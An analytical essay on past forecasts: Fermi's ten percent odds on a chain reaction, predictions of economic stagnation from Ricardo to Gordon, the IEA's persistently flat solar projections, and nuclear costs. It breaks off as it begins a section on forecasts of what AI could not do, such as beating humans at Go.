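In Rome, Enrico Fermi was already bombarding one element after another with neutrons. When his team reached uranium, they split it without noticing, because the foil they had used to screen out its natural radiation also stopped the fragments. The chemist Ida Noddack sent Fermi a paper suggesting that the nuclei might have broken apart, but he found it too speculative, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. So fission, which would refute the moonshine remark, was happening in a laboratory within two years of it. Meanwhile some experts became more pessimistic.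 Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Lev Landau, a Soviet theorist, had given a better answer in 1934. He said that getting nuclear energy with charged particles looked like science fiction, but that if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set".

Szilard himself gave up on 21 December 1938, when he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and her nephew Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty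 to ignore his letter.

### Fermi's ten percent

Heavy nuclei contain a larger proportion of neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the fragments of a split uranium nucleus have too many neutrons. Szilard saw at once that the fragments should emit some of them. He expected war and wanted to keep any evidence of this from the Germans. Fermi had emigrated to New York, where Szilard was also living. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia University physicist who had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933, to speak to Fermi.

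Szilard recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940* that Rabi told him Fermi had said "Nuts", and that he and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi explained that there was a "remote possibility" that uranium emitted neutrons when it split, which would make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds, he would get excited.

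Szilard, who was a party to the argument, recorded the story many years later. The conversation probably took place at the end of January 1939, since he says that he then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, and that letter is dated 2 February. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a recent retelling by If Anyone Builds It from the debate about AI, goes straight from the street crossing in 1933 to Fermi's office, which makes the estimate of ten percent look bolder than it was. Ten percent would have been bold in 1933, when nobody knew of a suitable element, but it was cautious after the discovery of fission.

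Szilard thought that he and Fermi differed less about the physics than about what to do. Both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing the possibility down, as a careful scientist does with an untested claim. To Szilard it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions, as an engineer designs a bridge for a heavier load than he expects. Two people can agree that the probability is ten percent and still disagree about what to do. If a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution would prevent a share r of that loss, the precaution is worth taking when p × r × L exceeds the burden of taking it. This can be true even when p is below one half. Rabi's answer was about L, the size of the loss.

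Fermi's best reply would have been about r, because Szilard's precaution was secrecy, which worked only if every laboratory cooperated. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision to hold back the Columbia results. Joliot then published his own results, and Columbia followed. Secrecy was still possible, though. Byers (2002) notes in *Fermi and Szilard* that physicists later withheld their uranium results until after the war.

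Fermi tested the possibility even though he had played it down. He set up an experiment to look for the neutrons, and so did Szilard, who borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium. The radium's rays knocked slow neutrons out of a block of beryllium, so any fast neutrons had to come from uranium that the slow ones had split. On 3 March 1939, about five weeks after Fermi gave his estimate, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw fast neutrons after a single afternoon's work. They found about two for each neutron the uranium absorbed, which made Fermi's estimate out of date.

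### Whether ten percent was too low

A chain reaction first required fission to release neutrons. The fragments might instead have turned their surplus neutrons into protons, as many radioactive nuclei do. Bohr argued in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The rest absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A reactor using natural uranium also needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi and Szilard tried water and thought they had shown it would work, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. Graphite was better, but a trace of boron could spoil it. Four independent conditions that each have a 56% chance will all hold about one time in ten, so someone who thought each step slightly more likely than not could reasonably have arrived at Fermi's figure.

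Ten percent looks low as an estimate for neutron emission alone. Robert Oppenheimer had at first "proved" that fission was impossible, yet within minutes of seeing the evidence for it he suggested that it should also release neutrons. Fermi's words, as Szilard remembered them, don't separate neutron emission from a chain reaction, so nobody can now say which one he meant. The outcome alone does not show that his estimate was wrong, since events with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten. But the outcome is nine times as likely under a forecast of 90% as under a forecast of 10%, so this single case is some evidence that a more confident forecaster was nearer the truth.

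A stronger criticism is that people did little about a ten percent chance, even after the March experiments had raised that estimate. Fermi spent the summer of 1939 on cosmic rays. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940. Later the chairman of the government's uranium committee dissolved its technical subcommittee because he feared a Congressional investigation if half a million dollars was spent on a reaction that proved impossible.

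Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining reaction on 2 December 1942, nine years and 82 days after Rutherford's speech and less than four years after Fermi spoke of a "remote possibility". The reaction grew slowly enough to control because just under 1% of the neutrons emerge some seconds late. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts five years from Szilard's idea to fission, nine to the first self-sustaining reaction and twelve to the bomb.

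The lag is longer if one takes Rutherford's words strictly, because he spoke of a source of power and the Chicago reactor produced only about half a watt on its first day. Engineers first generated electricity from a reactor in 1951, eighteen years after he spoke in Leicester, and the "commercial" value mentioned in Eve's version took a few more years. People who expected nuclear energy also misjudged the timing. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane was confident that people would eventually release it, but he expected them to reach the moon first.

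## Forecasts that economic growth would end

Unlike Newcomb and Rutherford, who doubted that something new would happen, the economists who lived through the Industrial Revolution doubted that existing economic growth would last. In 1776 Adam Smith described countries that had acquired their "full complement of riches" and could advance no further. David Ricardo in 1817 and John Stuart Mill in 1848 expected economies to end up in a stationary state, in which neither the population nor the stock of capital grows. Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016), in *Secular stagnation*, describe this as a common view at the time and say that Smith was unaware of how much Britain's economy was about to change.

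Ricardo argued that the limited supply of good land would eventually end economic growth. A growing population needs more food, so farmers plough poorer fields or put more workers on the good ones. Either way, each extra worker adds less food than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. Food becomes more expensive, so employers have to pay higher wages to keep their workers fed, and landlords charge more for the good fields. Profits fall until they are too low to reward investment. People then stop adding to the stock of capital, and growth ends.

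Suppose that doubling the number of workers and tools on a fixed amount of land multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Output per worker then falls by about 21%. Britain's population doubled between 1801 and 1851, so the danger was real. But if production methods improve by a little under half a percent a year, they offset the whole loss over those fifty years. Whether growth ends depends on which effect is faster, and the classical economists had no good way to estimate the speed of improvement. They knew that better machines and farming methods postponed the stationary state, but they expected each delay to be temporary. Britain also began to import much of its grain, in effect using other countries' land, while a growing share of its output came from factories, which need little land.

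Mill wrote that the stationary state, in which growth has ended, was always close but receded as countries approached it. He gave no date, so nobody can calculate a lag for his forecast, and no amount of growth could have refuted it. He liked the prospect, because he thought people could go on improving their minds and manners after they stopped getting richer.

### Level forecasts and trend forecasts

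A forecast of the stationary state is a level forecast, which is a prediction that a quantity, here output per person, will stay at its present value. A trend forecast is a prediction that the quantity will keep changing at its past rate.

Suppose a country's output per person is $50,000 and has been growing by 2% a year. The level forecast is $50,000 for every future year, and the trend forecast is $50,000 × 1.02^t after t years. If growth continues at 2%, output per person reaches about $55,200 in five years, so the level forecast is already 9% too low. Output per person doubles in 35 years and reaches about $362,000 in a century. If a forecaster had mismeasured past growth as 1.8%, the trend forecast for that year would be about $298,000, which is 18% too low, while the level forecast would be 86% too low.

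The United States has been much like this imaginary country. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, calculates that American output per person grew by an average of 2.0% a year from 1891 to 2007, increasing about tenfold. *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II* (Fogel 2005) gives a similar long-run figure, 1.9%, for the world's leading economies. A forecast that output per person would stay the same failed within a few years from almost any starting date in that period. A forecast of about 2% annual growth did well for over a century, though not in every decade. American output per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and forecasts that had extended the 1929 trend were too high until the Second World War.

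So "the future will resemble the past" can mean that the level will persist or that the rate of change will, and the two forecasts contradict each other whenever the rate is not zero. Yudkowsky's claim that people who expect continuity have a success rate of zero is about right for forecasts that output per person will stay at the same level for several decades, but wrong for forecasts that it will keep growing at the same rate. Even when growth is steady, the way people live can change. During Gordon's 116 years of 2% growth, Americans went from horse-drawn carriages to jet aircraft.

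A trend forecast depends on which stretch of the past the forecaster measures. Someone in 1750 who measured growth over the previous few centuries would have found very little, and so would have forecast almost no growth. That person would have missed the Industrial Revolution, because growth has sped up over the long run.

### Hansen's address of 1938

The best-known American forecast of stagnation came at the end of the Great Depression. The economy had been recovering but fell sharply again in 1937. In December 1938 Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, used his presidential address to the American Economic Association to explain why recovery had failed. He called the condition secular stagnation, "secular" meaning long-term, and described it as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy and depressions which feed on themselves", with a persistent core of unemployment.

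Hansen argued that when households and firms save part of their income, somebody has to borrow and spend those savings on new houses, factories and equipment, or sales fall and people lose their jobs. He thought three things had created most of the demand for such investment in the past, and that all three were weakening.

He stressed population growth most. A town that gains 100 families a year needs 100 new houses a year. If it starts to gain only 50, builders lose half their work even though the town is still growing. This is an example of the accelerator principle. Investment depends on how fast demand is growing, so it can fall when growth merely slows. American population growth had slowed a great deal by the 1930s.

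The settlement of the West had been another source of demand. Building railways, farms and towns had absorbed savings for a century, but the 1890 census reported that there was no longer a continuous frontier line. Cars and electricity then created demand for roads, power stations and cables. Building these supported the economy in the 1920s, but most of the stimulus was over by the end of that decade, and Hansen saw no new industry of comparable size. He thought lower interest rates would make a few more projects worthwhile, but that without more people or new inventions, firms would soon run out of those too.

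Hansen's thesis was a forecast about jobs that depended on policy, not a forecast that production would stop growing. Fogel says the dispute was about whether the country would have permanently high unemployment unless the government spent heavily, even if output grew. Hansen's colleague Alan Sweezy wrote in 1943 that stagnation was compatible with rapid technical progress. American productivity grew by 3.8% a year between 1937 and 1940, according to figures by Gordon that Backhouse and Boianovsky quote. So the thesis was neither a level forecast nor a trend forecast of output per person.

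George Terborgh, who worked for an association of machinery makers, attacked Hansen's thesis in a 1945 book. He argued that by the end of the nineteenth century population growth had already been slowing and the frontier had closed, yet no lasting depression had followed. His employers had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the objection is good because it tests Hansen's causes against an earlier period in which two of them were already present. Hansen could answer that cars and electricity had made up for these changes. In that case his forecast depended mainly on his failure to foresee another such industry. That is weak evidence because, as Newcomb wrote, the nineteenth century's greatest inventions had not been things people had long hoped to achieve.

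Two of Hansen's three causes soon reversed, though the frontier stayed closed. Annual births in the United States rose from about 2.5 million in 1939 to 4.3 million in 1957. Television, passenger jets, plastics and computers became large industries, and millions of families moved to new suburbs.

### The post-war boom

Many economists expected the Depression to return when the Second World War ended. The armed forces were about to release more than 11 million people, and war industries another 9 million or more, into a labour force of about 60 million. But the recession of 1945 lasted only eight months, according to the economic historian Robert Fogel, and by 1953 unemployment was below 3%. American output in 1999 was 5.07 times its 1950 level. Fogel concluded that economists' forecasts at the end of the war had been "uniformly too pessimistic".

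The American population grew by about 83% over the same half-century, so output per person rose roughly 2.8-fold, or 2.1% a year, which is close to what a forecaster would have predicted by extending the trend from before the Depression. The same method would have underestimated growth elsewhere. Output per person in Western Europe grew by about 3.8% a year during the boom, twice the long-run rate of the leading economies, and Japan's rose tenfold in four decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists widely regarded East Asia's growth as a fluke that could not last.

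Ricardo's argument about land also returned in 1972, when the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and businesspeople, warned in *The Limits to Growth* that the world's population would soon exceed the planet's capacity. Fogel replies that between 1961 and 2000 the population doubled and the calories available per person rose by 24%.

One of his cases resembles the zero-success-rate argument. Demographers had predicted that birth rates in poor countries would follow death rates down after about twenty years. By 1973 this had not happened, and leading demographers began to declare the theory dead. Birth rates then fell quickly. China's total fertility rate was 4.8 children per woman in 1970 and 1.7 in 2003. The demographers had treated two decades without the predicted fall as a refutation, although the theory predicted a delay of about that length.

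Fogel's evidence is limited because he discusses the debates that economists remember and does not count forecasts. He also repeats a story told by Simon Kuznets, the economist who did most to create national income statistics, that economists in 1850 and again around 1900 thought recent progress too great to continue. None of them are named in the story. Some of Fogel's examples are forecasts that were too optimistic. In the 1960s and 1970s economists made a game of guessing when the Soviet Union's income per person would overtake America's, and in the 1980s some of them did the same with Japan. Both sets of forecasts extended past trends, and they failed because the faster-growing country slowed down. Around 2000 Fogel forecast that China would buy 45 million cars a year by 2025, and by 2004 he thought this might prove too low. In 2024 Chinese manufacturers sold about 31 million vehicles,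 including lorries and exports.

Hansen never accepted that the boom had refuted him. In 1954 he called the previous fifteen years a "remarkable laboratory experiment" in what American business could do when demand was strong enough, and he credited the federal government with that demand. Backhouse and Boianovsky largely agree with his logic. If the thesis is that a rich economy will stagnate unless the government supports demand, then a boom with that support does not test it. They add that Hansen had predicted in 1943 that a "fairly prolonged postwar boom" was possible, so he did not share the pessimism of 1944.

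The years just after the war were a partial test, though. Federal spending fell from about 40% of national output in 1945 to less than 12% in 1948, not far above its 1939 share of about 10%, and mass unemployment did not return. Hansen's defenders can reply that families were spending their wartime savings on cars and houses they had gone without, and that military spending rose again with the Korean War in 1950. This is plausible, so we can't tell from the boom whether stagnation was possible. But the boom does count against Hansen's 1938 claims about population and new industries, which were his stated reasons for expecting stagnation in the United States in particular. The conditional version is still tenable, but it gives no forecast of growth to anyone who doesn't already know what governments will do.

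### Gordon's forecast of slow growth

Economists began to take stagnation seriously again after the financial crisis of 2008. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived Hansen's phrase "secular stagnation" in 2013 and, like Hansen, blamed weak demand. Gordon, in his 2012 paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, was instead pessimistic about supply, meaning how much the economy could produce with everyone at work.

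Gordon argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional because its great inventions changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Running water ended the carrying of water by hand. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner, and has not become faster since. Computers and the internet also raised productivity, but in his account the main effect lasted only from about 1996 to 2004. He asks readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or running water and indoor toilets, and expects few to give up the water and toilets. He also lists "headwinds" to growth, including an ageing population, a slowdown in the spread of education, rising inequality and public debt.

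In a 2014 paper, Gordon forecast that output per hour in the whole economy would grow by 1.3% a year over the 25 to 40 years after 2007. He expected hours worked per person to fall by about 0.4% a year as more people retired, so output per person would grow by only 0.9% a year, less than half the old trend. He expected incomes outside the richest 1% to grow even more slowly.

Gordon's forecast relied on a judgement about inventions nobody had yet made, although it was not a level forecast and he did not argue that growth must fail because it had lasted so long. He defended that judgement by citing old predictions that had proved accurate, including some by Jules Verne. Kuznets had cited Verne to make the opposite point, that even a writer bolder than the economists had been too timid.

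Nearly nineteen years of Gordon's period have passed, and American output per person has grown by roughly 1.3% a year since the end of 2007. That rate can be compared with three forecasts that someone could have made then.

| | Growth per year | Total rise, end of 2007 to autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level forecast | 0% | 0% |
| Gordon's forecast | 0.9% | 18% |
| Actual growth (approximate) | 1.3% | 27% |
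| Trend forecast from 1891–2007 | 2.0% | 45% |

Gordon's forecast was too low, but it has been closer to actual growth than the trend that had worked for over a century. The comparison favors him slightly, because he made his forecast several years into the period and already knew about the financial crisis and the weak recovery. Fogel did worse. At the end of his review, he suspected that economists in 2024 would look back and see how pessimistic they had been in 2004.

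### Productivity since 2019

Gordon's record looked better in 2019 than it does now. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour grew 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, compared with an average of 2.1% since 1947. These figures cover nonfarm businesses and exclude government, so they usually run a few tenths of a percentage point above Gordon's measure, and his forecast of 1.3% fitted that period well.

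Growth has since picked up. Output per hour grew by an average of 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In that last quarter it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but a single quarter is a poor guide, and the rise over the full year was 2.1%. The quarterly figure may well be revised up, because BLS published it on 5 November, before the Commerce Department raised its estimate of economic growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% on 25 November (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026).

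Productivity growth has returned to its post-war average but has not clearly exceeded it. Over the whole period since 2007, it has averaged about 1.75% a year, which is below the post-war average and only a little above what Gordon's forecast implies for businesses. A few more years at 2.2% or higher would make his forecast much too low.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for Congress, expects output to grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, according to *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). The projection includes an allowance for AI, which Reuters' *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) puts at a tenth of a percentage point a year. That would make the economy about 1% larger after a decade, but slow growth in the number of workers offsets the gain, so CBO left its growth forecast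 for later years about where it had been in January 2025. CBO's forecast is essentially the recent trend with a small correction. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, the Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, which would be a break with that trend.

Even CBO's small allowance for AI has critics. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the recent productivity gains probably come from the job market. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, in case demand recovered, and have since let hours fall back, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Luck points out that total output has grown no faster than before the pandemic, whereas in the internet boom of 1995 to 2000 growth rose to about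 5% a year.

He also compared industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus labour by 2021 cut hours the most afterwards. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the first part of the acceleration. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the detailed industry figures stop at 2024 and AI systems have become far more capable since.

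If the hoarding explanation is right, the productivity gains should fade, because firms can shed surplus workers only once. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a report in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has slowed, as Luck would expect, but it has not fallen back to the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019. Slower growth would affect the government's finances long before anyone could settle whether the gains are temporary. CBO estimates, according to CSIS, that productivity growth lower by a tenth of a percentage point adds about $300 billion to federal deficits over ten years. Luck calculates that if all the gains from shedding labour disappear, the government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more.

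## Forecasts of flat growth in solar power

Newcomb, Rutherford and Hansen each made too few forecasts for anyone to calculate a meaningful failure rate. Solar power forecasts provide a better record. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which rich oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* nearly every year and has included projections for solar panels since 2002. De Vos and de Jager (2014) point out in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* that this regularity lets anyone compare the projections with what happened, although people who build scenarios seldom like reviewing their old ones.

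Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the forecasts in 13 IEA Outlooks against the solar capacity that the world actually added each year. Every time, he wrote, the IEA had assumed that the industry "would hardly grow or even contract" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth?*, 2017). In his chart, actual additions form a steeply rising curve, and the forecasts are nearly flat lines branching off it, because each forecast started from the latest, higher figure and then levelled off.

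A flat line on this chart represents a forecast that total capacity will rise by the same amount every year. Actual yearly additions grew from about 17 gigawatts (GW) in 2010 to about 605 GW in 2025, or roughly 27% a year. At that rate, a flat forecast is 70% below actual additions after five years.

### Projections and outcomes

To build a scenario, the IEA's modellers make assumptions about population, economic growth, fuel prices, technology costs and government policy, then calculate which power stations would meet the demand for electricity. The main scenarios differ mostly in policy. Evans (2026), in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’*, lists the present ones. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario, the usual central case, adds firmly developed plans. For a third scenario, the modellers start from a climate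 target and work out what would meet it.

The central scenario of the 2010 Outlook projected that the world would reach about 180 GW of solar capacity in 2024, but the world passed that total in early 2015. Later projections started higher but had the same shape. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) describes one from early 2016, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes the one from 2018. The figures for the two latest Outlooks come from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* and from *Predicting Solar*, by the blogger Cremieux.

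| Projection | Solar to be added per year | Actual additions | Source of projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 GW from 2016 | About 75 GW in 2016, 605 GW in 2025 | Business Insider |
| 2018 Outlook, central scenario | Steady decline to about 90 GW by 2035 | About 135 GW in 2020, 605 GW in 2025 | pv magazine |
| 2025 Outlook, current and stated policies | Averages of 540 and 650 GW to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025, probably 515 to 585 GW in 2026 | TaiyangNews |
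| 2026 Outlook, central scenario | About 600 GW until 2040 | Too early to say | Cremieux |

The 605 GW figure is the IEA's own count, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*. Such counts differ partly because some measure the direct current that panels produce and others measure the alternating current that reaches the grid.

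The same agency made all thirteen of Hoekstra's misses, using similar methods, about one industry that kept growing, so they are closer to one mistake repeated each year than to thirteen independent failures. He also chose solar because it had grown so fast. In pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland describe a wider check of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022. They found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar were far too low. Total demand changes slowly, so a forecast of little change is usually about right.

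Political bias explains at most part of the IEA's low forecasts. Some critics do suspect it, including Hans-Josef Fell, the president of the Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy. He told the German broadcaster DW that the IEA reflects its member governments' commitment to fossil fuels. But commercial forecasters, whose clients pay for accuracy, made similar mistakes. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to reach no more than 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The world installed nearly 600 GW in 2024. BloombergNEF, another research firm, admitted that its own forecasts had almost always been close to the outcome or well below it.

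### How output lowers cost

For many mass-produced goods, unit cost falls by a roughly constant share each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Engineers call this an experience curve, or Wright's law. If that share is L, the cost after n doublings is the starting cost multiplied by (1 − L)ⁿ. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* puts L for solar at 20 to 25%.

At the end of 2018 the world had about 500 GW of solar capacity and was adding about 100 GW a year. If additions had stayed at 100 GW a year for twenty years, roughly as in that year's Outlook, the total would have reached 2,500 GW, five times as much, or 2.32 doublings. If L is 20%, equipment that cost $1.00 per watt in 2018 would then have cost about $0.60 (0.8^2.32) in 2038. So on the flat path solar becomes 40% cheaper, yet annual purchases don't rise. Koomey thought this inconsistent, because cheaper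 panels should attract more buyers, whose orders would raise output and lower the cost again. The total actually passed 3,000 GW in 2025, after seven years rather than the 25 it would have taken on the flat path.

Koomey looked for the cause by comparing the scenarios. In the 2017 Outlook, renewing policies that were due to expire nearly doubled yearly installations by 2040, and more ambitious policies roughly doubled them again. He inferred that the IEA treated policy as the main, perhaps the only, cause of growth. He also guessed that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much wind and solar a grid could take. He and his colleagues had found three layers of such limits in a US government model, and the limits kept wind power out even under high carbon taxes.

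Outdated cost figures may also have contributed to the flat forecasts. A solar executive complained in the trade magazine PES that the IEA's cost figures for 2012 were two to three times market prices. His American example, a price of under $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, exaggerates the gap because a federal tax credit lowered what buyers paid.

Installed costs have fallen faster than Koomey's range implies. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* that they fell 88% between 2010 and 2025. Capacity grew almost sixtyfold over the same years, which is nearly six doublings, so costs fell about 30% per doubling. Some of this fall may not last, because most Chinese panel makers are now selling at a loss.

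### Tests of trend-based cost forecasts

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections were made with the large energy and climate models that governments consult. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over ten years, and no projection reached 6% a year. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. Simple extrapolation of the earlier trend did much better than the models.

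Experts asked directly for forecasts did not do well either. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts based only on past costs, and checked both against costs in 2019. The trend-based ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress for nearly all the technologies.

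Testing trend methods on solar could bias the results, because researchers may choose it knowing that its trend continued. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) guards against this by using 53 technologies. It forecasts later costs from each past date, using only the data available then, and measures the errors. Costs tended to keep changing at their past rates, though these rates differed greatly between technologies and the errors were larger for longer forecasts. Solar module costs had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980.

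The evidence is weaker on *why* costs fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on cumulative output with forecasts based only on the passage of time and finds that their errors are highly correlated. This is expected if output grows at a steady rate, because cumulative output then doubles at regular intervals and the two rules give nearly the same answer. The rules give different answers if output stops growing. Twenty years of 100 GW a year would lower costs by 40% under the output rule in the example above, and by 88% if costs fell 10% a year regardless of output. Either way, the flat projection combined large cost reductions with no increase in sales.

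### "None of which is a forecast"

The IEA says its critics misread the Outlook. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) says the agency presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", and DW quotes the agency's complaint about "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook".

This answer is partly right. A stated-policies scenario is a conditional claim about how much solar the world will install if governments do only what they have firmly planned. Many governments did more than that, and an outcome under different policies does not refute the claim, just as the post-war boom did not refute the conditional version of Hansen's thesis.

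But it doesn't explain why the forecast was flat again every year. Each Outlook included the policies that governments had adopted since the previous one. Koomey asks why growth would stop if the policies that had caused it stayed in place. A fixed yearly quota might stop growth, but many countries paid a set price to anyone who connected panels. China stopped paying national subsidies for most new solar projects in 2021, and its yearly installations rose from about 55 GW that year to about 217 GW in 2023.

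The climate-target scenario also counts against the defence, since the IEA does not limit it to existing policy. Lopez and colleagues report that yearly additions in the 2022 version peaked at 657 GW in 2040. Actual additions had already reached 593 GW in 2024, without the policies needed to meet the target.

The IEA also publishes actual forecasts in a separate series on renewable energy, and these were often too low as well. *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reports that in May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% compared with figures only six months old. The defence shows that the IEA did not predict flat solar growth unconditionally, but there is still evidence that it misjudged how solar responds to falling costs. Governments and investors who took the central scenario as the likely future still got a number that was much too low.

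### The fall in installations in 2026

The IEA stopped using its current-policies scenario after 2019. It revived the scenario in 2025 after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, and kept it in the Outlook of 19 November 2026. In 2025 it said solar additions would stall under current policies because fitting more solar power into electricity grids was getting harder (pv magazine). Panels in one region all produce most at midday, so each new panel adds electricity to the market mainly when there is already plenty.

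In the new Outlook, as reported in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, solar electricity output rises from 2,723 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 9,381 in 2035 under stated policies, or 8,347 under current ones. The average yearly increase is about 670 terawatt-hours in the first scenario and 560 in the second. Output grew by about 600 in 2025, so both scenarios are again close to straight-line growth.

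This time, recent news supports the forecast of flat growth. pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026) reports that China added 111 GW in the first nine months of 2026, down from 240 GW a year earlier, when developers had hurried to finish before a change in electricity pricing. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that analysts forecast the first worldwide fall since 2018. In early 2025, BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of installations in 2026. It now expects 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026).

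In its renewables report the previous autumn, the IEA had forecast a slight slowdown from 2026 (pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025)). The forecast got the direction right, and its emphasis on policy looks better after what happened in China. Cremieux estimates 515 GW for the year and finds that a simple trend rule would have given 772 GW, so repeating the previous year's figure came closer than extending the trend.

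One bad year is not much evidence about 2040. Cremieux tested his method on past years, using only the data available at the time, and its average error was about 21%, half that of the IEA's estimates. His model gives only a one-in-five chance that additions in 2030 will be 600 GW or less, but he wrote the post in under an hour, so the exact odds deserve little weight. His test of upper limits is more useful. In 2015, a curve fitted to many countries' records implied that solar would level off at 6% of electricity. The same exercise gave 9% in 2020 and gives 22% now, and each time the leading country was already above the limit. Growth in solar must end eventually, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell when from the shape of the curve. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA's latest actual forecast is for 3,600 GW between 2026 and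 2031, again about 600 GW a year.

### Nuclear power

Extrapolating from trends worked badly for nuclear fission. Early American reactors became cheaper per kilowatt as builders moved from small demonstration plants to large ones, and orders grew quickly. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had only 104 that year.

*How predictable is technological progress?* compares nuclear power with solar because both came into use in the 1950s. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) to 82 cents in 2013. The cost of nuclear electricity varied widely but generally doubled or tripled, even though engineers gained far more experience of building reactors. Factories make panels by the billion to nearly the same design, so a small improvement soon spreads to all of them. Builders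 put up large reactors one at a time on separate sites, often to changed designs, while safety rules tightened and delays added interest charges.

A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated the early fall in reactor costs would have made the same kind of argument as one who extrapolated the fall in solar costs in 2010. The solar forecaster had better evidence, because solar costs had been falling for more than thirty years, while commercial nuclear power was less than fifteen years old in 1970. Fusion power has never been sold, so there are no commercial costs to extrapolate.

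## Forecasts of what AI would not do

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, forecasters had no long trend to extrapolate, unlike forecasters of solar costs. They asked what a computer would need to do a task and guessed how long people would take to provide it. Enough of them gave dates that their guesses can be checked, and some were far too late while others were far too early.

### Go, 1997 to 2016

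In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Programs were still weak at Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. Two months later the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, as saying that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer.

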